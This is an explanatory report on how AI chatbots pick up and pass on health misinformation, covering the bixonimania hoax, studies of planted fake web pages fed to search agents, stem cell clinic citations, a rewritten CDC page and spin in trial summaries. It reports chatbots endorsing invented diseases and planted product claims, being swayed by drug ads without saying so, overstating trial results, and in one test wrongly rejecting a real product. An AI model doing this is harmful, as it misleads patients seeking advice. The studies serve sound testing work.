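In November 2024 the peer-reviewed medical journal *Cureus* published *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2024), a real study of 250 people with dark circles around their eyes at a hospital in northern India. While discussing whether screens make dark circles worse, the paper called bixonimania "an emerging form" of the problem and cited one of the preprints.

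Smithsonian magazine takes such citations as a sign that the scientists had not read the preprints. Reuther (2026), in *Fake Diseases and Fake Papers*, suggests that some researchers let AI find their references. Both explanations are guesses, and Banchhor and colleagues may instead have read only an abstract. The abstract of the April paper contains no jokes.

*Cureus* retracted the article on 30 March 2026, about a week before *Nature* published its report. On 10 April, Preprints.org withdrew *Bixonimania* for "fabricated and non-authentic content". It has also taken down the April preprint.

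### Live search or training data

The chatbots' answers and their dates are observations. How the fake texts reached the chatbots is an inference.

Osmanovic Thunström designed the experiment partly with training data in mind. Developers train LLMs largely on text from Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation that has been copying web pages since 2007, and she expected some filter to keep her texts out. But the dates suggest the earliest answers came from live search rather than training data. Copilot and Gemini gave those answers four weeks after the first blog post, and developers usually need much longer to collect text, train a model on it and release it.

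Perplexity's answer is the clearest evidence for live search, because the preprint with the same figure had been online for only a day. The first blog post, "How many people suffer from Bixonimania?", may also have given the figure, but it was only six weeks old. Copilot's answer is weaker evidence, because a model without any source mentioning bixonimania could still call it intriguing and rare by accepting the question's premise. ChatGPT's answers could have come from a search, from training or from the wording of the questions.

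Osmanovic Thunström also believes that the *Cureus* article made chatbots treat the condition as more credible, because it appeared in a peer-reviewed journal. That is plausible, but testing it would require asking the same models the same questions with and without the article.

The case also does not show how often chatbots would have misled ordinary users. Some of the questions they answered named bixonimania. When Osmanovic Thunström described only symptoms, the chatbot first suggested conjunctivitis, allergies and other likely causes. It suggested bixonimania only after she ruled those out and mentioned spending a lot of time in front of a screen.

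Chatbots could still suggest the condition in 2025, according to *Scientific American*. After *Nature*'s report, several began to give corrected answers. This is weak evidence that they had become better at judging sources. A search for the name now brings up news stories about the hoax, so even a chatbot that repeats whatever it finds would answer correctly.

### Few sources and a scientific style

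The experiment probably worked mainly because almost nobody else had used the name. Search results and LLM training text include corrections of common myths, but everything about bixonimania came from the people who had invented it. No doctor had a reason to debunk a disease nobody had heard of. Osmanovic Thunström ran no campaign to spread the name, and she had expected that chatbots would not pick it up from only a few mentions.

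The preprints also looked like research. They had abstracts, statistical tests and long reference lists, and the May paper had an ethics statement. The jokes took up only a small part of the text. This may explain why Banchhor and colleagues cited one of the preprints, but the first chatbot answers came almost two weeks before either was online, so blog posts were enough to produce those answers.

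In a much larger experiment, published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in February 2026, Mahmud Omar and colleagues tested whether LLMs are more likely to accept false claims that sound professional. They gave more than 3.4 million prompts to 20 models, including GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Gemma 3. All of these models are far behind current ones.

The models had to detect whether a text contained incorrect or fabricated medical information. *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation*, a summary of the study, describes three kinds of text. Some were real hospital discharge notes. Two physicians had added one false recommendation to each note, such as telling patients with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus to drink cold milk. The models were also given 140 online forum posts that repeated common health myths, and short clinical scenarios that physicians had checked.

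Dennstädt's *Medical False Statements* reports that the models accepted the false claim in 46.1% of cases with discharge notes and 8.9% of cases with social media posts. The models also seldom accepted the false claims in the clinical scenarios.

Eyal Klang, one of the study's senior authors, concludes in Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* that for these models, how a claim is written matters more than whether it is correct. The gap between hospital notes and forum posts does not quite show this, because they differed in their claims as well as their style. The forum posts included myths about garlic and mammograms, which many web pages have presumably debunked, while physicians made up the notes' recommendations for the study. So the gap could exist because the models had seen fewer corrections of the claims in the notes, as with bixonimania.

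Omar and colleagues also presented the same claims with different arguments attached, which is a better test. Overall, the models accepted a claim more often when the prompt added that an experienced senior clinician had confirmed it. The endorsement had this effect with the discharge notes and the clinical scenarios, but made no material difference with the social media posts. Perhaps an expert's endorsement has little effect when a model already identifies the claim as a myth.

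When the prompt added that many people supported the claim, the models accepted it in about an eighth of cases, down from nearly a third. They may have learned to associate appeals to popularity with misinformation. Like the appeal to authority, a warning that ignoring the claim could have serious medical consequences raised acceptance.

Results varied widely between models. GPT-4o accepted 10.6% of the false claims, while a small version of Gemma 3 accepted more than 60%. Extra training on medical text did not reliably help, but larger models generally did better, so the averages may overstate the risk from leading chatbots. However, the researchers had told the models to look for errors, which someone asking about a symptom would not normally do.

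### Planted pages and newer models

*How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, June 2026) gives a better idea of how newer models handle false web pages. It tested 13 models as search agents, meaning LLMs that decide what to search for, read the results and make a recommendation. Eleven of the 44 questions were about health, for example which supplements to take for type 2 diabetes.

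The researchers built a simulated search service and added fake pages to its results, so they put nothing false on the real web. The pages promoted invented products and services. A model failed if it recommended one of these, even if it also told the user to consult a doctor. No model recommended the invented products or services without the fake pages.

| Models | Health cases in which the model endorsed the planted claim |
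|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4-mini, GPT-5.4-nano | 0% |
| Grok 4.3, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Claude Haiku 4.5, Kimi K2.6 | 1.5% to 4.5% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus, MiniMax-M2.7 | 7.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 12.1% to 15.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 19.7% |

The average for health was 6.9%, compared with about 19% for legal questions and 22% for consumer technology. Each model faced only 66 health cases with fake pages, so small differences between models mean little. In about 7% of the health cases where a model did not endorse the planted claim, its answer still shifted noticeably towards it, though some of this shift may be ordinary variation between answers.

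The results show that models can respond very differently to the same false pages. They don't measure how often real users get bad advice, because the simulation guaranteed that the model's first search returned a fake page, which a real search engine might never show. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have also released newer models since.

The models that did best seem to have resisted the planted pages in different ways. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged those pages as suspicious and answered from the others. GPT-5.4-mini searched less and apparently relied more on its training. Relying on training should work for diabetes supplements, which people have written about at length, but it would help less with a newly invented disease.

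Telling the models to examine sources more critically also reduced the share of planted claims they endorsed. Across all four subjects, that share fell from 17.4% to 6.1% for MiniMax-M2.7, but only from 31.4% to 24.6% for Gemini 3 Flash.

Too much suspicion also causes errors. In a separate test without any fake pages, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 about add-ons for OpenClaw, a real AI assistant. It wrongly rejected OpenClaw or its add-ons in 8 of 10 cases. A chatbot that dismissed every unfamiliar name would also dismiss real, newly described diseases, since those too begin with a handful of papers. The chatbot could more usefully tell the user how little evidence it has found, for example that the only sources are a blog and two unreviewed papers with the same lead author.

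### Objections to planting the papers

Osmanovic Thunström told Scientific American that her team had consulted physicians and patients to make the experiment as harmless as possible. But the people who asked chatbots about their eyes had not agreed to take part.

The team's description of the condition could also have caused harm. The April preprint claims that doctors often confuse bixonimania with conjunctivitis, and that most patients recover after two weeks of wearing glasses that filter blue light. Someone with an eye infection who got this information from a chatbot might have bought the glasses and put off seeing a doctor, and such a case may not have been recorded.

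Reuther asks whether the team should have left the preprints online. By the end of April 2024, the team had evidence that chatbots would repeat the invention. Withdrawing the April preprint then, and never posting the May one, would probably have kept bixonimania out of *Cureus* and spared Banchhor and colleagues a retraction. Leaving the preprints up did reveal that a fake disease could get through peer review, which is worth knowing, but Banchhor and colleagues had not agreed to be test subjects.

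A simulation like the one Chen and colleagues used avoids these problems, but it cannot show whether a real search engine would find a false page. Osmanovic Thunström warns that others could use the same weakness maliciously, which is a good reason to test real systems. Researchers testing on the real web could still set a fixed end date and publish a correction as soon as chatbots repeat the claim.

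### What a reader would have found

Most readers of AI answers do not open the sources, but here opening one could have exposed the error. The April preprint states in its results section that the paper is made up, and the Starfleet professor appears near the end. Noticing either takes no medical training, but it does require reading past the abstract, which gives the figure of 1 in 90,000 that Perplexity repeated. In the lozenge example, by contrast, nothing on the company's page revealed the problem.

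The hoax was harder to detect from the *Cureus* article. Before its retraction, a reader would have found three authors from a hospital's dermatology department, 250 real patients and one sentence about bixonimania with a reference. To discover the hoax, the reader would have had to look up that reference and read past its abstract.

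## Clinics selling stem cell treatments as cited sources

Many web pages about stem cell treatments come from businesses that sell them. Jeremy Snyder, a professor of health sciences at Simon Fraser University in Canada, and colleagues asked six chatbots whether stem cells help with autism, Alzheimer's disease and cerebral palsy. Of the links in the answers, 23.4% led to for-profit businesses selling treatments to the public. The study appeared in November 2026 in *Connections Digital Health & AI*, a BMJ journal.

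Stem cells can develop into other types of cell. Doctors have used blood-forming stem cells for decades to treat leukaemia and some other blood diseases. For the three conditions in the study, Snyder calls the research promising but says much more is needed to confirm any benefit. Companies in many countries sell the treatments anyway. *Digital Archiving of Direct-to-Consumer Marketing Claims* describes patients who suffered serious complications from unproven stem cell products, and others who lost money because of misleading advertisements.

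### How often chatbots linked to businesses

Researchers ran 540 queries in London, Montreal, New York, Paris and Toronto, according to Simon Fraser University's *New study warns of dangers behind AI chatbots and 'concerning' health advice* (2026). The chatbots gave 5,025 links, or about 9.3 per answer. An average of about 2.2 links per answer, or 23.4%, went to businesses.

The chatbots vary widely around this average. The last column of the table shows how many links to businesses an answer from each chatbot would contain if every answer had 9.3 links.

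| Chatbot | Share of links to for-profit providers | Links to them per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama (Meta) | 53% | 4.9 |
| Gemini | 28% | 2.6 |
| ChatGPT | 24% | 2.2 |
| DeepSeek | 8% | 0.7 |
| Claude | 4% | 0.4 |
| Grok | 0.8% | 0.07 |

On these figures, Llama would give about five such links per answer and Grok about one in every 13 answers. The real gap may be wider. The simple average of the six percentages is 19.6%, and the overall share can exceed that only if the chatbots that cited more businesses also tended to give more links.

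Research institutions accounted for 49.1% of the links, news media for 11.9% and community organisations for 9.7%. Government and other public institutions accounted for 3.7%, so the chatbots linked to businesses about six times as often as to public institutions. The university names the chatbots but not the model versions. Companies often change their models and search systems, so the ranking may already be out of date.

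Snyder and colleagues classified the sources but did not measure whether the answers were accurate or what readers came to believe. A chatbot could link to a clinic as an example of a business selling unproven treatments, or could exaggerate the benefits while citing only universities. When Agnoli and colleagues audited AI Overviews, they found almost no relationship between the quality of the sources and that of the summaries. Apart from the sources, there is some reason to worry about answers on stem cells, since the older chatbots that Tiller and colleagues audited did worse on that topic than on vaccines or cancer.

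### How clinics borrow the language of research

Snyder and colleagues cite earlier findings that clinics exaggerate the benefits of stem cells, play down the risks and use scientific language to seem legitimate. *Untested, unproven, and unethical*, a 2015 article, describes these practices in Australia, where at least 17 private clinics offered treatments made from patients' own stem cells. Their websites listed conferences their staff had attended. Some claimed patents that did not seem to be in the Australian patent database, or mentioned clinical trials that had not progressed in more than three years. Some stated that the treatment worked but added a disclaimer calling it experimental, so a chatbot could accurately quote either the claim or the disclaimer without the other.

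*Online marketing practices of regenerative medicine clinics in US-Mexico border region*, a 2021 study, found that only six of about 110 clinic websites in Tijuana cited peer-reviewed articles or other reputable scientific sources, all of which reported animal experiments. Only one website claimed a university affiliation, and 15 mentioned a professional society. Thirteen clinics claimed that Mexican regulators had licensed them, although the regulators had licensed only ten clinics in total.

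A clinic can cite a real animal study and describe it correctly without giving a parent any reason to think the treatment would help a child. *Weighing up the evidence used by direct-to-consumer stem cell businesses* catalogues the kinds of evidence on US clinics' websites. It suggests that strong clinical evidence is not a key reason for the market's growth, because the market thrives without it.

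Some clinics also claim to treat an implausible range of diseases. *Regulated, reliable, and reputable* mentions one that the US Federal Trade Commission fined for false advertising. The clinic had claimed that a single product could treat Parkinson's disease, multiple sclerosis, cerebral palsy, strokes, heart attacks and several other conditions. A doctor would probably find such a list suspicious, but a search system that matches pages to questions could return the clinic's website for questions about any of those diseases.

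### Pages written for search engines

Businesses already have a reason to write pages that rank well in ordinary search results, a practice called search engine optimisation. The same pages can end up in AI answers. Marketers now sell similar services aimed at chatbots, under names such as "answer engine optimisation".

Snyder and colleagues found that 17.3% of the links to for-profit providers led to clinics that offer applied behaviour analysis, a therapy for autistic people that has nothing to do with stem cells. The researchers had not asked about this therapy. They believe the clinics wrote pages about stem cells only to appear in related searches and attract parents who were looking for something else.

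These clinics want the parent as a customer, but they sell a competing therapy, so they don't necessarily want the parent to believe in stem cells. Some of their pages may even advise against stem cells. If we exclude these clinics, for-profit providers still account for 19.4% of the links, down from 23.4%.

Live search may have made ChatGPT rely more on businesses as sources. In 2023, when ChatGPT mostly answered from its training, *Using A Google Web Search Analysis to Assess the Utility of ChatGPT* found that its answers about stem cell therapy drew mostly on academic and government sources, while Google's drew on a wider mix that included commercial sites and social media. By the time of Snyder's study, about a quarter of ChatGPT's links led to businesses. The two studies asked different questions, so live search is only a possible explanation.

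### Ordinary health questions

Chatbots seem to cite fewer businesses when people ask about more common subjects. In *Authority Signals in AI Cited Health Sources*, Jacques, Datuowei and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.2 Pro 100 questions on 11 January 2026, requesting sources each time. They chose the questions at random from a collection of common health searches.

The researchers classed 75.7% of the 615 sources that ChatGPT cited as coming from established institutions, a group that includes hospitals, government agencies and journals, but also Wikipedia and the news media. Another 12.4% came from commercial health information sites and 11.9% from the websites of professional practices, which are the closest equivalent to Snyder's clinics. Government sources made up 19.3% of ChatGPT's citations, while government and other public institutions made up 3.7% of the citations across Snyder's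 six chatbots.

The comparison is rough because the studies sorted their sources differently and may have used different versions of ChatGPT. But a difference would make sense, since hospitals and health agencies publish pages about most common conditions, while sellers have the strongest reason to write about stem cells for autism. Sellers can therefore supply many of the sources on some subjects even when the figure for health questions in general is reassuring.

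Readers who preferred recent pages with references would have tended to favour professional practices over medical institutions. Jacques and colleagues found that 19.2% of the practices' pages listed references, compared with 13.3% of the institutions' pages, and that 61.6% of the practices' pages carried a date from 2024 or later, compared with 41.0% of the institutions'.

A source can also have an interest in the answer without selling anything. In August 2025 the Campaign for Accountability, a US watchdog group, asked five AI search tools whether an abortion pill could be reversed. The tools routinely directed users to an anti-abortion helpline that promotes an unproven and potentially dangerous treatment, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Chatbots Give Harmful Tip to Users Seeking Abortion Reversal* (2025).

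### Why an accurate quotation can mislead

Suppose a clinic states on its website that 16 of 20 parents noticed an improvement in their autistic child's speech within six months of a stem cell treatment. A chatbot repeats the figure accurately and links to the page.

The figure is still very weak evidence that the treatment works. Many children's speech improves over six months anyway, and the clinic had no untreated group to compare them with. Parents who have paid for an expensive treatment also hope to see a change. The clinic may have asked 60 parents and heard back from 20. The clinic could have reported the figure honestly despite these problems, and, as with the lozenge, checking the chatbot's sentence against the page would not reveal them.

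The reader's one clue is that the page belongs to a business selling the treatment. "You have to look at the motivation of the people behind the link," Snyder told Simon Fraser University. This is good advice and takes no medical training to follow. But most people don't open the links, and Snyder also describes many of the parents as vulnerable and desperate for help. Recognising the motive would give them a reason to doubt the claim, but they would still have to look elsewhere to find out whether the treatment works.

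A chatbot could help by stating the source's financial interest alongside the claim, for example "a company that sells this treatment reports that 16 of 20 parents noticed an improvement". It could add that the company had no comparison group. To do this reliably, the model would have to identify who published the page and give the claim less weight if the publisher sells the treatment.

### Whether models discount interested sources

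The most direct evidence on commercial influence comes from an experiment with drug advertisements, which Mahmud Omar and colleagues at Mount Sinai published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in November 2026. Omar's team had also run the large experiment on false medical claims in hospital notes and forum posts. In the advertisement experiment, they gave 12 models 33 clinical cases written by physicians and asked them to choose a treatment. Some prompts included a clearly labelled, real drug advertisement immediately before the case.

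*AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* (Shryock, 2026) reports that models chose the advertised drug in 47.6% of answers with the advertisement and 35% without it. In four cases, models went from never choosing the drug to always choosing it. The patient and the treatment options stayed the same, so a model that ignored the advertisement would have chosen the drug equally often with and without it. In a subset of answers that the models wrote in their own words, only 29.9% mentioned the advertisement.

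Many of these answers were medically reasonable, because the models often switched between appropriate treatments. The advertisements did not clearly increase recommendations of unsupported supplements or obviously worse drugs. This is mildly encouraging about the risk of models recommending stem cell treatments, which are more like the supplements than an approved drug. However, the experiment did not test unlabelled marketing, such as a clinic's article about autism.

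Scientific presentation may influence models more than it should. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026), two researchers at Amazon, showed six models a workplace chat in which four sources gave estimates of some quantity, such as how common a disease is. The models included Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4. In the main comparisons, one source disagreed with the other three, and the researchers varied how it presented its evidence. They then measured how far the model's own estimate moved towards that source:

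Influence = (model's estimate − average of the other sources) / (dissenting source's estimate − average of the other sources)

A score of 0 means the model sided with the majority, and 1 means it adopted the dissenting estimate. In one chat about what share of its customers a company keeps, the majority put the figure at about 82%. An analyst put it at 49%, with a margin of error dozens of times too small for the number of customers in the data. Claude Sonnet 4.5 noted that the margin looked suspicious, decided to give the analysis significant weight anyway, and settled on 52% to 55%. The upper end of that range gives a score of (55 − 82) / (49 − 82) = 0.82.

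Impossible statistics influenced the models almost as much as valid ones. Opus 4.5 scored 0.67 with the impossible statistics and 0.68 with the valid ones, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.48 and 0.58. Jargon from the wrong field had hardly any influence. A clinic that describes a plausible procedure and reports a precise success rate might therefore influence the models more than one that writes about quantum healing.

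Pradhan and Goley conclude that telling models to check the statistics makes them sceptical of good and bad evidence alike, though their results for Opus 4.5 are a little more encouraging. Telling it to check that the numbers were consistent lowered the score by 0.24 when the statistics were impossible and by only 0.05 when they were valid. The same instruction lowered Sonnet 4.5's trust in impossible and valid statistics about equally.

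The experiment also varied whether the source disclosed a conflict of interest, but its main findings are about how evidence is presented and do not settle whether disclosure makes models more careful. It also used workplace chats, not web pages. A better test for stem cells would follow the recommendation from Omar's team that developers compare a system's answers with and without promotional material. Researchers could ask the same question about autism with and without the clinics' pages among the search results, and see whether those pages made the answer more favourable.

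### A government page that changed

Snyder contrasts a business trying to sell something with Health Canada, Canada's health department. Official pages are usually safer, but governments can also publish distorted information. In November 2025 the CDC, the main US public health agency, rewrote its page on vaccines and autism at the direction of Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary and a longtime opponent of vaccines.

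The earlier version of the CDC page stated that studies had shown no link between vaccines and autism, according to *After unprecedented autism-vaccine messaging change, scientists, advocates say CDC no longer trustworthy*, a report from CIDRAP, an infectious disease news service at the University of Minnesota. The new version calls this "not an evidence-based claim", on the grounds that research has not ruled out a link with vaccines given in infancy. The page kept its old heading, "Vaccines do not cause Autism", but added an asterisk. KFF Health News reports that Senator Bill Cassidy, whose vote helped confirm Kennedy, said he had secured a promise that the CDC would not remove such statements.

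A spokesman for the health department told CBS News that the update showed a commitment to transparency and "gold standard science", and that existing studies had not definitively ruled out a link between vaccines and autism. That is true only in the sense that no study can completely rule out any suspected harm, including a link between vaccines and broken legs. A large study can show that any increase in risk is below a certain amount, but not that it is exactly zero. Alison Singer, president of the Autism Science Foundation, called this kind of wording a common tactic for casting doubt on vaccines, as Goodman (2025) reports in *CDC website changed to include false claims that link autism and vaccines*.

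The new page also leaves out a large study that found no increase in autism after the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine, according to a CNN report in The Atlanta Voice. It mentions a 2025 Danish study that found no link between aluminium in childhood vaccines and any of 50 disorders, but does not accept its overall conclusion.

### How the new wording affects readers

Robert Böhm, a social psychologist at the University of Vienna, and colleagues tested the two versions in an experiment that *Science* published in 2026. They divided 2,989 US adults into three groups. One read the earlier statement, another read the new one, and a control group read neither.

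People who read the new statement judged vaccines to be riskier and trusted the CDC less, according to CIDRAP's *Words matter*. They were also more prone to conspiracy-based reasoning, and the effects were similar whatever their politics. CIDRAP says they were less likely to get recommended vaccines, but LISAvienna, an Austrian life science organisation, describes this as a lower intention to get vaccinated. The distinction matters because, in the HPV vaccine trial by Sehgal and colleagues, higher intentions did not measurably increase vaccination. These reports do not give the size of the effects.

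Many Americans have no firm view on whether MMR vaccines cause autism, so a cautious-sounding official statement would not have to overcome one. In April 2025, 63% of adults had heard the claim that they do, but fewer than 5% thought it definitely true, according to KFF's *A CDC Website Change May Contribute to the Public’s Uncertainty*. Most chose "probably true" or "probably false". In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, true claims had almost no advantage over false ones among people who were unsure of the answer.

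The CDC's name still lends some credibility, though less than one might expect. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Americans more likely to accept guidance from AMA than CDC* reports that 52% of adults were at least somewhat confident that the agency provides trustworthy information about vaccine safety and effectiveness.

### Whether chatbots repeat it

Böhm's participants read the statements directly, not through a chatbot. No one appears to have published a test of how often chatbots cite the rewritten page, repeat its wording or warn users about it.

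*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) rated models' answers about vaccine safety from 0 (anti-vaccine) to 10 (the scientific consensus). GPT averaged 9.80 and Claude 8.44 when users gave no information about their views, and neither average changed much when users said they were sceptical. So these models had not generally adopted the CDC's new position by September 2026. But GPT-5.5 was the only rater, and the audit did not test what models write when given the CDC page.

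The US government also has a chatbot, America.gov. For *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*, a September 2026 CBS News report, Gounder asked it 37 questions on autism, vaccines and other subjects, and found that it got some right and some wrong. The test doesn't show whether other companies' chatbots rely on the CDC page.

Either result is plausible. A model's training text contains decades of statements that vaccines do not cause autism, and a web search would also find many critics of the new page. But retrieval is normally meant to replace outdated information with the latest version, and here the latest version is worse. A rule that favours government websites, as Agnoli and colleagues recommend, would also favour this page. DeVerna and colleagues' proposal to use only sources that professional medical societies have vetted would work better, if the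 societies rechecked pages whenever they changed.

Researchers could test this without putting anything false online. They could place the old and new versions of the CDC page in simulated search results, as Chen and colleagues did with invented products, and ask several models whether vaccines cause autism. Some questions should ask for the CDC's position, because a correct answer to those must report the new wording and explain what is wrong with it.

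## Research papers that overstate their results, and summaries that repeat them

Research papers are usually better sources than a clinic's website, but researchers can also gain from a favourable result. Journals tend to prefer positive findings, and researchers sometimes describe their results as better than the data show. This is called spin, and can be deliberate or careless. An LLM that summarises such a paper accurately will repeat the spin, and may add its own exaggerations.

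### An invented trial

Suppose researchers give a new treatment to 100 patients and a placebo to another 100. Before they start, they register the trial's primary outcome, which is the main result they will judge the treatment by. They choose the share of patients who recover within a month. In the treatment group 52 recover, and in the placebo group 48. The difference is 4 percentage points, but chance could easily produce a difference of that size:

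standard error = √(0.52 × 0.48 / 100 + 0.48 × 0.52 / 100) ≈ 0.071

95% interval = 0.04 ± 1.96 × 0.071 ≈ −0.10 to +0.18

The treatment might therefore raise the recovery rate by 18 points or lower it by 10.

The researchers then look at subgroups. Among patients under 50, 21 of 30 recovered with the treatment and 12 of 30 with the placebo, which is a statistically significant difference when taken alone. But among the older patients, 31 of 70 recovered with the treatment and 36 of 70 with the placebo. The more subgroups researchers check, the more likely they are to find a significant result by chance. With ten independent subgroups and a treatment that does nothing, the chance that at least one looks significant is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

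The researchers begin their abstract with the younger patients and conclude that the treatment significantly improved recovery in people under 50. A 35-year-old asks a chatbot about the treatment and reads that "in a randomised trial, it significantly improved recovery in people under 50", with a link to the abstract. The sentence matches its source, which is a real trial published in a real journal, but it still misleads the reader.

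*Detecting Spin in Clinical Trials with Large Language Models* (Ajdovec, Robnik-Šikonja and Šuster, 2026) cites audits that found spin in 47% to 71% of the abstracts of trials that failed to confirm their hypothesis, depending on the medical field. *Reporting of primary endpoint and associated spin in randomized myeloma trials*, a review of 71 trials in a type of blood cancer, found spin in 25 of them. Twenty of the 25 used optimistic language, such as "encouraging" for a result that was not significant, 12 emphasised secondary outcomes and only 6 emphasised subgroups.

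### Cancer abstracts with and without spin

*Caught in the Web of Words* (Yun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether spin affects how LLMs interpret a trial. It used 30 cancer-trial abstracts, each of which overstated the benefit of a treatment that had no statistically significant effect on any primary outcome. For an experiment published in 2014, other researchers had rewritten each abstract without the spin, keeping it within 25 words of the original length. They had also replaced the drugs' names with labels such as "treatment A", so nobody could rely on what they already knew about a drug.

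In one trial, 400 women with advanced breast cancer received one of two drugs. The original conclusion was that treatment A was "at least as effective" as the other drug and that the results slightly favoured it. The rewritten conclusion was that treatment A was not more effective.

Yun and colleagues gave both versions to 22 LLMs, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Llama 3 and several models with extra medical training. All are much less capable than the models of late 2026. For each abstract, the models rated how likely the treatment was to benefit patients on a scale from 0 to 10. Clinicians and cancer researchers had answered the same question in the 2014 experiment.

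Spin raised the experts' ratings by 0.71 points and the models' ratings by 3.38 points on average. The effect was larger for each of the 22 models than for the experts. The experts also rated the trials in the spun abstracts as slightly less rigorous, which suggests some experts had noticed a problem.

Some of the models' reaction may have been reasonable, because the rewritten abstracts sometimes contained extra facts. In the breast cancer example, the new version added that death rates were similar with the two drugs, which would make a careful reader think a little less of the treatment. But the experts saw the same extra facts and changed their ratings much less, so the models probably relied more on the wording of the conclusion.

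Yun and colleagues then asked the models to summarise each abstract at about a ten-year-old's reading level. Three of the LLMs rated the treatments again from the summaries alone. Their ratings were 2.5 to 4.3 points higher, depending on the model, when the summary came from a spun abstract, which shows that the plain-language summaries had kept the spin.

It is less clear how much these summaries would mislead people, because no lay readers took part and the models that rated the summaries were unusually sensitive to spin. Yun and colleagues also could not tell whether the summaries made the spin worse or only preserved it.

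### Why recognising spin was not enough

When asked whether an abstract contained spin, the models were right 67% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right 97% of the time. But even for the models that were right more than 80% of the time, spin affected their ratings of a treatment's benefit more than it affected the experts' ratings.

A model can detect spin in a paper and still overrate the benefit. Detecting spin requires comparing the paper's conclusion with its numbers, but a model can rate the benefit by accepting the conclusion, and the question includes no instruction to check it.

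Yun and colleagues tried several prompts that brought the two tasks together. The table shows how much spin still raised the benefit rating.

| What the prompt contained | Effect of spin (points out of 10) |
|---|---|
| Only the question about benefit | 3.38 |
| The model's own earlier verdict on whether the abstract had spin | 2.59 |
| The correct verdict | 1.94 |
| An instruction to look for spin first and then rate the benefit | 1.14 |

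Looking for spin helped more than being told whether the abstract contained it, presumably because a label doesn't explain what is wrong with the abstract. One example, which resembles the invented trial, was a study of an addition to colposcopy, an examination of the cervix. The spun abstract emphasised that the addition found more precancerous changes in women with mildly abnormal test results, although there was no significant difference across all the women. GPT-4o Mini rated the benefit at 7 with the spun abstract and 3 with the neutral one. When it had to look for spin first, the ratings were 4 and 2.

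The prompts worked less well on a second set of 150 abstracts, from orthopaedics, emergency medicine and obesity research. Spin raised the ratings of these abstracts by 1.99 points. Giving the models the correct verdict cut this to 1.05 points, but giving them their own verdicts made no difference. These results are harder to interpret because GPT-4o had rewritten the abstracts to remove the spin and may not have removed all of it.

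No one appears to have repeated this experiment with the models of late 2026. The closest later test is *Large Language Models for Supporting Clear Writing and Detecting Spin* (2026), in which Koechli, Dennstädt and colleagues asked three OpenAI models whether each of 250 cancer trials had met its primary outcome. The best model, o1, dates from December 2024. It was right about 92% of the trials when given only the abstract's conclusions and 97% when given the title and full abstract.

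The model o1 classified ten trials as successful when given only their conclusions, but not when given the full abstracts. Six of these conclusions did not mention the primary outcome, and another mentioned an improvement in a subgroup. So a fairly capable model can avoid being misled by a conclusion if it is given the results and a precise question. But people usually just ask whether a treatment works, which is closer to the question that misled the models in the experiment by Yun and colleagues.

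### Summaries that claim more than the paper

A model can also exaggerate the findings of a paper that doesn't overstate them. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by 10 LLMs with the original 200 abstracts and 100 full articles from leading journals. They tested the newer models, such as ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in March 2025.

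They looked for three changes that make a finding broader:

- A statement about the people in a study becomes one about a whole category, such as "patients with diabetes".
- The past tense becomes the present, so "the drug reduced pain" turns into "the drug reduces pain".
- A description becomes a recommendation.

One abstract reported that two specific weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3's summary described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for these patients. The summary omitted the doses, the 26-week period and the comparison with a placebo, and added a claim that the drug was safe.

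Peters and Chin-Yee also compared summaries of the full articles by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek with summaries that experts had written for doctors in *NEJM Journal Watch*. The LLM summaries were more likely to contain a broad conclusion, with an odds ratio of 4.85 (95% interval 3.06 to 7.70). If 40 of 100 expert summaries had a broad conclusion, this ratio would mean that about 76 of 100 LLM summaries did, which is about twice as many, not five times.

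Telling the models not to introduce any inaccuracies made broad conclusions more likely, with odds 1.9 times as high as with a simple request for a summary. Only 20 of the 100 original medical abstracts had a broad conclusion. The table shows how many of their summaries did.

| Model | Simple request | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 46 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
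| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |

Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracies may have made them more likely, much as people told not to think of an elephant think of one. This explanation is speculative, and they tried only one such instruction. In the conspiracy theory experiments, asking GPT-4o to make accurate claims sharply reduced the number of false ones it made. The two results may differ because inventing a fact is a more obvious inaccuracy than leaving out a qualifier such as "in this trial".

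Unlike the other models, none of the three Claude models differed clearly from the original abstracts in how many broad conclusions they drew. This finding is less reassuring than it sounds, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet drew 40, twice the original number. Lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's wording is, also helped a great deal, but people using an ordinary chatbot usually can't change it.

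These figures probably overstate how often summaries mislead readers in ways that matter. Peters and Chin-Yee counted a change from "was associated with" to "is associated with" as an overgeneralisation, even if the summary made clear that it was describing one study. They also did not check whether the broader claims were true. Some would be, since researchers run trials to learn about people outside them. Experts wrote the human summaries for other experts, so the LLMs might have compared better with university press releases.

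Still, lay readers may struggle to correct for such wording. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2025) report in *Generics in science communication* that laypeople, scientists and LLMs interpret claims like "statins reduce cardiovascular events" differently. A scientist may read that as shorthand for an average effect in certain patients, while someone taking statins may read it as a guarantee that the drug will work for them.

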